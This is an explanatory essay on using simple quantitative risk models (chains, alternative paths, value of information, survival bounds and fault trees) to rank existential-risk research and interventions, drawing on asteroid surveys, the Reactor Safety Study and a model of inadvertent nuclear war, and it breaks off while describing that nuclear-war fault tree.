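# Simple quantitative models of existential risk as guides to research and intervention

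## What a simple risk model is, and two things it can be used for

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers discuss causes such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Either outcome could be about as bad as extinction, and existential risk analysts worry about both.

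No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from historical records. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that extinction from exogenous threats, where the data are more robust, is extremely unlikely, and that uncertainty about human-made threats is far greater. Analysts often estimate the risk from a human-made threat by breaking the catastrophe into parts that are easier to judge, assigning each part a probability and combining the probabilities arithmetically.

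Some people build these small models to estimate the total risk well enough to narrow the range of values a reasonable person could believe. Others build them to find out which research or intervention would achieve the most, and a model can be useful for this even if it leaves the total as uncertain as before.

### A chain of three steps

A parameter is a number that a model takes as input, such as the probability of one step. A model's structure is its set of parameters and the way they combine. In a chain model, every step must happen for the catastrophe to occur, so the analyst multiplies the step probabilities. Each is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

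Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a chain of this kind. They write the probability that a given hazard causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe at all, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents any long-term recovery. Each factor corresponds to a layer of defence that has to fail: prevention, then response, then resilience. A terrorist group's engineered virus would have to escape prevention, outrun the public health response and finally reach people on submarines and in isolated communities.

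Suppose an analyst is unsure of all three numbers for such a hazard. She is 90% confident that c is between 0.3 and 0.6, that g is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that e is between 0.01 and 0.5. (These figures are invented.) What range should she give for p?

Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.03%, and multiplying the three high ends gives 15%, which is 500 times as much. This range is too wide. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) warn in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that simply multiplying ranges overstates the uncertainty, because several extreme values seldom occur together.

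The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution that matches her range for it. A computer draws a random value for each parameter, multiplies the values and records the product, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the recorded products is her range for the total.

For this example the answer also comes out by hand. Let each parameter have a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and let the three be independent, so that learning one would tell her nothing about the others. The width of each range on the logarithmic scale is the logarithm of its high end divided by its low end: ln 2 = 0.69 for c, ln 5 = 1.61 for g and ln 50 = 3.91 for e. Independent widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

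√(0.69² + 1.61² + 3.91²) = 4.29, and e^4.29 ≈ 73 (in this last expression e is the base of natural logarithms).

So the total spans roughly 0.08% to 5.7%, a factor of about 73, with a median near 0.7% and a mean of about 1.5%. Because a lognormal has no upper limit, a little over 1% of the draws give the extinction step a probability above 1, which is impossible. Setting those draws to 1 barely changes the range.

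The squared widths also show each parameter's variance share, the part of the spread in the result that its uncertainty causes, measured here on the logarithmic scale.

| Step | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Variance share | Range of the total if she learned this step exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe begins (c) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 2 | 3% | factor of 69 |
| It becomes global (g) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5 | 14% | factor of 53 |
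| It ends in extinction (e) | 0.01 to 0.5 | 50 | 83% | factor of 6 |

To narrow the range for the total, the analyst should study the extinction step. Knowing that step perfectly would cut the factor from 73 to about 6, while knowing perfectly how catastrophes begin would barely narrow the range.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parameters are independent. For example, bad global governance might make a catastrophe more likely both to begin and to spread, so an analyst who is unsure how bad governance will be should expect high values of c and g to occur together. The more closely the parameters move together, the wider the range becomes. If all three always rose and fell together, it would reach the 500-fold ratio that came from multiplying the ends.

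The simulation also covers only doubt about the numbers, not structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right steps and connections. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) raises a broader concern about very small estimates. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument may rest on a flawed theory, a bad model of the problem or an arithmetic error. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. More random draws from the same model would not remove this kind of doubt. The paper uses published risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator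 near Geneva, as its test case.

### What a ranking needs

In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish the purposes a probability can serve. Prediction requires accuracy, for instance when pricing insurance or weighing the expected costs of a measure against its benefits. Setting priorities requires only a ranking, since policymakers might only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another. Rowe and Beard also include coordination, where different groups need a figure they can all accept for the time being, even if it is only an extreme upper bound.

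Seth Baum goes further in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He argues that putting a number on a risk may matter only when the number affects a decision. For example, an action that lowers the risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the numbers than in the underlying analysis and what they can learn from it.

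Few actions have no downside, though, and most choices are between actions that compete for the same money. To rank those actions, an analyst needs to know how much each would lower total risk. Leverage is the proportional fall in total risk that follows from a given proportional fall in one parameter. In a pure chain, every step has the same leverage, so halving any one of c, g and e halves p, whatever their values.

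In this model, a step's leverage does not depend on its share of the variance. In the worked example, the extinction step accounts for 83% of the uncertainty and the onset step for 3%, yet halving the probability of either reduces the risk by the same amount. An analyst who used variance shares to guide spending would favor the extinction step for no good reason.

Halving any probability in the chain halves the total risk, so the probabilities alone cannot rank the interventions. The analyst also needs to know what each reduction would cost. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking how many times a given budget could halve each factor. If $100 million would halve the onset step twice or the extinction step once, the money should go to the onset step, because a quarter of the original risk would remain instead of half. This holds whether the total risk is 0.08% or 5.7%.

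Comparing absolute changes would mislead her, because cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, an amount that depends on the other two factors. Some factors are also much harder to halve than others. A large asteroid that caused a catastrophe would very likely cause a global one, so for asteroids g is close to 1 and there may be little anyone can do to lower it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflection and food security instead. Since the cheapest measures in any layer run out, they expect a large budget to be spread over all the layers with a decent chance of stopping the hazard.

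They leave out interactions between the layers, which can make the calculation wrong. Their example is a pandemic in which traffic restrictions slow the spread but also slow research on a treatment that would have made the disease non-fatal. The restrictions lower g and raise e, so their value is their net effect on the product.

### Alternative paths

The tie between steps breaks once a catastrophe can arrive by more than one route. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (the initials stand for global catastrophic risk), gives the formula for independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

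p_total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The product of the brackets is the chance of escaping every route, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the risk from an engineered pandemic is 2% and the risk from a nuclear war is 0.2% (again, invented figures), the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998, or 2.196%. Halving the pandemic risk lowers the total to 1.198%, a fall of 45%, while halving the nuclear risk lowers it only to 2.098%, a fall of 4.5%.

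Here the probabilities give a ranking even before considering cost, and nuclear measures would have to cost about a tenth as much per halving to be as cost-effective as pandemic measures. The ranking depends on the ratio between the two probabilities and hardly on their overall size. At 0.2% and 0.02%, halving the pandemic risk would still cut the total by about 45%, and halving the nuclear risk would cut it by about 4.5%. Halving the probability of any step within a path still halves that path's risk, so doing this for any step on the pandemic path also cuts the total by about 45%. A measure that halves the risk on both paths halves the total.

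This kind of ranking can reverse if the analyst has the ratio wrong or has missed a path altogether, a problem that a pure chain does not have. Barrett gives an example, which he calls notional, comparing a $7.5 billion programme to track and redirect asteroids with a $1,800 billion stockpile holding a year's food for all of humanity. When the model includes only impacts from space, tracking lowers the probability of global catastrophe about twenty times as much per dollar as the stockpile does. He then adds nuclear war, which he assumes is hundreds of times more likely than an impact by one of the visible asteroids, and which a food stockpile would also help people survive. With his asteroid figures unchanged, the stockpile now lowers the probability about two and a half times as much per dollar as tracking does.

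A model used for ranking needs less accurate numbers than one used for prediction, but a more accurate structure. Beard and colleagues value fault trees, diagrams that combine chains and alternative paths, for revealing preventive steps that people could take. But they warn that such a model must represent the system faithfully and in enough detail to capture a particular policy's effect, or it may mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence.

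### What an answer would be worth

Research competes for money with direct action, so an analyst may also want to rank the open questions. The analyst can rank them by variance share, which is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the total risk, or by value of information, which is how much an answer would improve a decision. The two rankings can differ widely.

Decision analysts define the expected value of perfect information as the expected result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected result of choosing now:

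EVPI = E[max V(a, θ)] − max E[V(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown quantity, a is an available action, and V(a, θ) is the amount of risk that a averts if the true value is θ. E averages over the possible values of θ, and max takes the highest value over the available actions. The two terms differ only in the order of E and max. In the left-hand term the decision-maker learns θ before choosing an action, while in the right-hand term she must choose one action for all values of θ.

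In a hypothetical choice between two ways of lowering the risk from advanced AI, containing an AI system is equally likely to be hard or easy. Action X averts 4 percentage points of risk if containment is hard, and nothing if it is easy. Action Y averts 1.5 points either way.

Without further research, the decision-maker picks X, which averts 2 points of risk on average, over Y, which averts 1.5. If she learned the answer first, she would pick X in the hard case, averting 4 points, and Y in the easy case, averting 1.5. She would then avert 2.75 points on average, so learning the answer would avert an extra 0.75 points.

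If Y instead averts nothing, X is at least as good as Y whatever the truth is, so she picks X with or without the research, and the answer is worth nothing. She is as uncertain as before about containment and about how much risk X would avert. The only change is that she no longer has a worthwhile alternative to X in the easy case.

The answer is most valuable when the choice between X and Y is closest. If Y averts 2 points, the same as X does on average, the answer is worth 1 point. Its value falls as Y improves beyond that, and reaches zero when Y averts 4 points, because Y is then at least as good as X in every case.

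Real studies give imperfect answers, so the value of perfect information is the most that research could be worth, as Barrett notes. Suppose a study of containment gave the right answer 80% of the time. If it found containment easy, X would avert 0.8 points on average and the decision-maker would switch to Y. The study would be worth 0.35 points, less than half the value of perfect information. A study that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because X would still avert 1.6 points on average after a finding of "easy", and she would stay with it.

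Barrett applies the idea to his asteroid and stockpile example, using his own formula based on risk reduction per dollar, which avoids having to put a price on a life. Perfect information is worth $400 million when the model covers impacts alone and $2 billion when it includes nuclear war. Unlike the standard formula, his can give research some value even when it doesn't change which option is best, provided that the research is cheap and removes enough uncertainty.

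### Narrowing for one analyst and between analysts

Hoping to narrow the estimate conflates two goals: a smaller range for a single analyst and a smaller gap between analysts who disagree.

Probability theory implies that a single analyst can expect new evidence to reduce her uncertainty on average, but not to move her mean estimate in a predictable direction. If she thought a study would probably raise her estimate, with no offsetting chance of a large fall, she should have raised it already. In the three-step example, her mean for the total is about 1.5%. It would drop to about 0.1% if she learned that the extinction step was 0.01, and rise to about 5.5% if she learned that it was 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, all the possible new means average to her original 1.5%.

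A study also reduces uncertainty only on average, and a surprising result can increase it. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that containment is hard, and a study with 80% reliability finds that it is, she should raise her estimate to about 31%, which leaves her less sure than before. The study is much more likely to find the opposite, which would lower her estimate to about 3%.

Someone who chooses by expected value uses the mean of an estimate, so narrowing the range around the same mean doesn't change her choice. Narrowing helps her when it moves the mean enough to change what she does, and the value of information measures this benefit.

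The step that contributes most to each analyst's uncertainty need not be the one they disagree about. Suppose two people use the same three-step chain and the same wide range for the extinction step, but one is confident that c is 0.4 and the other is equally confident that it is 0.004. For each of them, most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the extinction step. A perfect study of that step would narrow both their ranges but leave their totals a factor of 100 apart, because they disagree about c and neither is uncertain about it. Variance shares computed within one person's model cannot reveal this disagreement. Finding it requires comparing the two sets of inputs.

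Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to assess the danger of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Because the model was the same, the difference had to come from the inputs. Other disagreements are partly about definitions. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out that some studies count the collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe and others count only extinction, so two analysts can publish different probabilities without contradicting each other.

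Analysts who disagree widely about the total risk may still agree on what to do first. The two who differ a hundredfold over c both accept that halving any step halves the risk, so if they also agree on what each halving costs, they will rank the interventions in the same order. They can still disagree about whether the best intervention is worth funding over something else entirely, because that depends on the size of the risk.

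## Asteroids and natural extinction, where the estimates did narrow

Researchers have come closer to narrowing the risk estimate for asteroid impacts than for any other threat. For each size of asteroid, their model multiplies the frequency of impacts, the number of people an impact would kill, and the share of those asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

### Which asteroids to look for first

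A team of specialists worked the model through in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003). They considered asteroids whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's, and estimated the number wider than D kilometres as

N(>D) = 198 × D^−2.354

so halving the diameter multiplies the count by about five. Each of these asteroids has roughly 8.4 chances in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year.

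The team then sorted them into size classes. The class centred on 1.6 kilometres holds about 36 asteroids, so one of them should hit about every 3.3 million years. The team assumed that the resulting disruption of the climate would kill 10% of humanity, or 600 million people at the time. Frequency times deaths gives an average of about 184 deaths a year. The team expected astronomers to have missed a quarter of this class by 2008, which would leave about 45 deaths a year. Adding up all the classes gives these totals, with the team's minimum and maximum in brackets:

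| Type of damage | People affected per year, before any survey | Expected to remain in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Global climate effects | 1,011 (322 to 3,065) | 88 (3 to 695) |
| Tsunamis | 182 (59 to 379) | 156 (50 to 323) |
| Regional damage on land | 61 (35 to 106) | 51 (28 to 86) |

NASA had already used a cruder version of this calculation to decide which asteroids to prioritise. A 1992 report estimated that an impact large enough to damage the whole planet happens about once every million years and would kill a billion or more people, which averages out to on the order of a thousand deaths a year. This favoured starting with the asteroids wider than about 1 kilometre, of which there are only around a thousand, before the hundreds of thousands of smaller ones.

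The fuller model supports the choice. Global effects make up about 80% of the original total. The estimate for these effects is uncertain by a factor of ten, but they rank first across nearly all of that range. Even their minimum of 322 is three times the maximum for damage on land, though it is slightly below the maximum for tsunamis.

### The survey of the largest asteroids

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometre within ten years. Astronomers had traditionally put their number at about 2,000. By 2003 the estimate was 1,090 ± 180, and searchers had found around 60% of them, according to Universe Today. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011), which used data from an infrared space telescope, estimated 981 ± 19 and reported that astronomers had met the 90% goal. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations*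 (Tricarico, 2016) estimated 920 ± 10. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and an estimated 50 still to find, which makes the catalogue about 95% complete.

The stated margins of error were too narrow, since 981 ± 19 and 920 ± 10 do not overlap. Tricarico counted asteroids above a certain brightness, a common stand-in for a diameter of 1 kilometre, while the NEOWISE team worked from the heat asteroids give off. Still, the gap between estimates had shrunk from a factor of two to about 7%.

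Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its path, and if it will miss the Earth for the next century, they can exclude it from the remaining risk. The estimate falls even though the asteroid's orbit hasn't changed. If they had found one on a collision course, the estimate would have risen towards certainty. An asteroid wider than 1 kilometre hits about once in 500,000 years, so before the survey the chance of an impact within a century was about 1 in 5,000. With the 874 known asteroids ruled out, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 90,000, assuming that the 50 not yet found are no more dangerous than the rest.

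The average impact rate changed much less. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits about once every 11,000 years, and finds that recent estimates of impact rates are broadly similar to Öpik's 1958 estimate. The surveys mostly added knowledge of individual asteroids.

In the 2003 table, they also shrink the gap between the minimum and maximum estimates for global effects from about 2,700 deaths a year to about 700, but raise the ratio of maximum to minimum from 10 to more than 200. The asteroids still undiscovered are mostly smaller ones, close to the size at which global effects begin, and nobody knows exactly what that size is.

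### What remained, and the next telescopes

The 2003 team expected that, once most of the large asteroids were found, tsunamis would make up 53% of the remaining risk, global effects 30% and damage on land 17%. It recommended finding 90% of the hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million, to cut the remaining toll from about 300 people a year to under 30.

The shift towards smaller asteroids arose partly because the tsunami figure counts everyone living in the flooded area, though the team thought that most would escape and perhaps 10% would die. If we count only deaths, the remaining total is about 155 a year, and large impacts still cause more than half of it.

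Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, reran the analysis for NASA with nearly 60 million simulated impacts. Their wave model lowered the estimate of people flooded to about 40 a year, with about 3 casualties. They estimated that all impacts would cause about 2,500 casualties a year before any survey, roughly double the 2003 total. They expected about 180 a year to remain in 2023, 95% of them from global effects. Asteroids under 1 kilometre accounted for some of those, because an unusually fast or dense one can also disrupt the climate.

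Most of the case for a new search thus shifted from tsunamis back to climate effects, but Stokes and colleagues kept the 140-metre target. A search that could find objects of that size would also find most of the larger ones still undiscovered.

Comets fit the model less well. Long-period comets take more than 200 years to circle the Sun, and in 2003 astronomers rarely spotted one before it was inside Jupiter's orbit, about nine months' travel from Earth's. The 2003 NASA team put the threat from comets at about 1% of that from asteroids, and both teams advised spending on asteroids first. But the NASA team also thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that long-period comets cause most extinction-level impacts. In its tables, no asteroid wider than about 3 kilometres remains undiscovered after the survey, so comets account for all the remaining risk at those sizes. Comets would therefore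 rank near the bottom by average deaths but might rank at the top for an analyst concerned mainly with extinction. Reducing the risk would still require an affordable way to find or stop them.

The 140-metre target determined what kind of telescope to build. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* recounts that Congress gave NASA this target in 2005. NASA later said that it did not expect to meet a 2020 deadline with mainly ground-based telescopes. Stokes and colleagues concluded that the search required a space telescope, and that the best-value location was L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun.

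NASA designed NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope, for that position. It can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can, and it detects the heat of dark asteroids that reflect little light. Heat is also a better guide to size than reflected light. By the formula in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023), an asteroid that reflects 4% of sunlight must be 2.5 times as wide as one that reflects 25% to look equally bright in visible light.

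Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* that astronomers knew about 38% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, and that the NEO Surveyor telescope's five-year survey would raise this to about 76%. In May 2026 NASA was assembling and testing the spacecraft for launch no earlier than September 2027 (NASA, 2026).

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a ground-based telescope, began its ten-year survey at the end of June 2026 (Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026). Astronomers expect it to raise the known share of the larger near-Earth objects from 40% to 70%, according to *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*. Only 33 of the 11,000 new asteroids it found were near-Earth objects, and the largest of those was about 500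 metres across (Williams, *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory has Discovered 11,000 New Asteroids*, 2026). On these forecasts, neither telescope would reach 90% by itself. Most of the asteroids they find will be big enough to devastate a region but far too small to threaten humanity's survival.

### A bound from survival

A list of natural threats may be incomplete, and supervolcanoes and comets are harder to assess than asteroids. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already lasted to estimate how high the total rate of natural extinction could be, without listing individual threats.

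If the annual extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Suppose humanity has lasted 200,000 years. To find the rate that would have made this a one-in-a-million event, set e^(−μt) to one in a million, which gives

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

or about 1 in 14,000 a year. For a one-in-ten event the numerator is ln 10, or 2.3, and the rate is about 1 in 87,000. An earlier starting date lowers both figures:

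| Starting point | Years survived | Rate that makes survival a one-in-a-million event | Rate that makes it a one-in-ten event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

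These are likelihoods, meaning the chance of the observed survival if the rate had a given value. The chance that the rate has that value would also depend on what an analyst believed beforehand. The method gives only an upper limit, since one would also expect 200,000 years of survival if the true rate were close to zero. Still, the limit is low, because a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year puts the risk from all natural causes together at about 0.1% a century.

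### Could the survivors be misled?

Only a species that has survived can examine its own record. If writing and science take a long time to develop, everyone able to do this calculation will have a long past, however dangerous it was. A long record of survival might therefore reflect good luck despite a high extinction rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second random event to the model, in which a species becomes able to study its own history. In the simplest version, that event has the same chance of happening every year. Even if it takes an extremely long time on average, the 1 in 14,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000.

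The effect is small because high extinction rates leave little time for observers to emerge. Suppose observers take a million years to emerge on average, but species typically die out after 1,000. Nearly all such species would die out before producing observers, and the few that did produce them would do so after only about 1,000 years on average. Those observers would find that their species had a short history, so a history of 200,000 years remains strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

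The reply fails if observers can never emerge early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every observer would find at least that much history and could learn nothing from it about the extinction rate. The paper calls this implausible. It puts the chance of surviving that long under an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year at 1 in 200 million (its formula gives nearer 1 in 500 million). Survivorship could explain the record only if observers were even less likely to emerge early than humanity was to survive that long, and the paper finds no basis for such confidence. It also notes that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is good evidence that the timing varied, but weaker evidence that science could have arrived within the first few thousand years.

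Other evidence depends less on human survival. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may be more frequent than the bound, since one estimate is that an eruption ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 17,000 years. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

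### Why the record stops at new technology

Asteroids suited this kind of research because astronomers could count them individually and predict their paths with well-understood physics. The physics mattered a lot for tsunamis, where a new wave model changed the estimate more than years of searching had. The survival bound can be calculated without such detail about any hazard, but only from a very long record.

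The bound also assumes that today's risks are no greater than those in the record, so it excludes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Some natural threats are harder to classify because modern conditions may worsen them, such as a new disease spread by air travel. Under the bound, anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times.

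The record is too short to help estimate the risk from wholly new threats. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same formula, the chance of surviving that long falls below one in ten only if the annual extinction rate is above about 2.8%, and a rate that high would give humanity about a 94% chance of dying out within a century.

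## Fault trees for reactor accidents and for accidental nuclear war

A fault tree is a diagram used to estimate the probability of an accident from how often the parts involved fail. The analyst puts the accident at the top and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The method is useful when a technology is too new to have an accident record but its parts have been in use for a long time. In the early 1970s, no large commercial reactor in the United States had melted down, but engineers had some idea of how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed. The US government used fault trees for nuclear power that decade, and analysts have since applied them to nuclear war and, more recently, to AI.

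### How to calculate a fault tree

The branches of the tree meet at gates. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate requires only one, so she uses the earlier formula for alternative paths, which gives nearly the sum of the probabilities when they are small. For events that recur, such as leaks, she uses yearly rates and adds them at an OR gate. At an AND gate, she multiplies the event's rate by the chance that the safeguards fail when it occurs.

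In an example with invented numbers, a reactor's core melts if it loses its cooling water and the emergency cooling also fails. Water escapes through a large pipe break once in 1,000 years or through a small leak once in 100 years. The emergency system has two pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed.

loss of water = 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 a year

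emergency cooling fails = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

core melt = 0.011 × 0.0001 = 0.0000011 a year, or about once in 900,000 years

Multiplying the two pump figures assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose both run on one power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. Losing that supply is a shared-cause failure (engineers usually call it a common-cause failure), a single event that disables several safeguards at once. The chance that emergency cooling fails rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.001), or about 0.0011, and the core melts about once in 83,000 years, 11 times as often as before.

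| Improvement | Fall in core melts if the pumps are independent | Fall in core melts with the shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the rate of small leaks | 45% | 45% |
| Halve the rate of large breaks | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Halve one pump's failures | 50% | 4.5% |
| Halve the power failures | not in the tree | 45% |

An analyst who overlooked the power supply would underestimate the total risk and spend money on the wrong repair, because including the power supply moves better pumps from the top of the list of repairs to the bottom. She would still be right to rank small leaks above large breaks, because a power failure is equally harmful after either.

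### The Reactor Safety Study

When the US government first estimated how bad a reactor accident could be, it had little idea how likely one was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report estimated that a severe accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the commission conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

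The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, tried to calculate the probability of a core melt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. American reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which is weak evidence of safety. If each reactor had a 1.15% chance of melting down each year, there would still be a one in ten chance of a record that long, by the survival formula in the previous section. At that rate, the 100 plants that the team expected by 1980 would have more than one meltdown a year on average.

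The study's summary estimated that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for road accidents. It also estimated that other kinds of accident were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths.

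The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the results, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings, especially about the summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a review group led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" the margins of error. It blamed thin data, questionable statistical procedures and the team's inability to quantify shared-cause failures. It also found that the summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer relative to other risks than the evidence warranted.

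Harold Lewis's group nonetheless called the study a substantial advance. The group credited the team with mapping many of the sequences an accident could follow. It also judged that fault trees, combined with event trees (which trace what could follow a first failure), were the best tool available where the data were adequate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted all this in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent to Congress in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the statement also backed wider use in regulation of methods like those in WASH-1400, and in a 1979 letter that the commission released in 2024, it said it had not withdrawn its support for the study.

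The commission's secretary, Chilk, set out its instructions to staff in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1979). Staff could use the techniques to compare the importance of different accident sequences, provided that the sequences were similar enough for poor data not to spoil the comparison. They could use them to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data. This is nearly the same as the distinction between ranking and narrowing. The instructions listed research and inspection priorities among the most suitable uses.

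Regulators had not relied heavily on the overall figure in any case. An internal survey, which agency lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to the parties in a Kansas licensing case, found many documents that mentioned the study but only three uses that needed to be re-examined. In one, staff had used the study's overall probability of a core melt as the benchmark for a safety target.

### What Three Mile Island could confirm

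On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Admirers of the Reactor Safety Study often credit it with ranking small leaks, operator errors and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) as bigger risks than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. They see the accident as confirmation of that ranking.

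The accident followed a path of this kind. The President's Commission that investigated it found that a relief valve opened as designed when the pressure rose but then failed to close, so cooling water escaped as if through a small break. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Poorly trained staff misjudged the situation and turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. The Reactor Safety Study had named loss of coolant and transients as the two broad routes to a core melt. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, pointed out in his *Supplemental View* that analysts had predicted such an accident was possible, though he wanted more analysis of small breaks.

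So the fault tree already included this path, which supports the study's structure. The accident is weaker evidence for the ranking. Suppose one analyst attributes 90% of core melts to small leaks and transients, and another attributes 50% to them. An accident of this type shifts the odds in the first analyst's favour by a factor of only 1.8 (90 divided by 50). It would be strong evidence only if the second analyst had put the share at 10%, which would make the factor nine.

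One accident is even weaker evidence about the total. With one accident observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. The regulator had withdrawn its support for the overall figure before the accident, and a single accident was too little evidence to restore confidence in it.

The operators' mistakes in the accident also showed how hard it is to include human error in a fault tree. Staff who wrongly believe that a valve is shut may misread several instruments and interfere with several safeguards, so their mistakes have a shared cause. Treating those mistakes as independent and multiplying their probabilities would make such an accident look much less likely than it is.

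The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept using fault trees and related techniques, which it calls probabilistic risk assessment, and now gives them a major role in regulation alongside engineers' qualitative judgement.

### From a false alarm to a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it takes to be a counterattack. They left out deliberate first strikes and launches without leaders' authority. The model follows American procedure and assumes that Russia's is similar:

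1. A satellite or radar indicates a missile, and officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate.
2. If a different type of sensor confirms the indication, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a coordinated response.

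The model adds a shortcut for crises, when a single sensor's alarm can go to the president if officers fail to explain it in time. An OR gate joins the calm and crisis branches. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear attack that one country blames on the other, but in the model ordinary false alarms are far more likely to reach the president.

Published alarm counts cover only the United States from 1977 to 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year. They held two threat conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. No American alarm is known to have reached an attack conference. In 1995, the launch of a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a roughly equivalent alarm in Russia, and the country's leaders decided not to respond.

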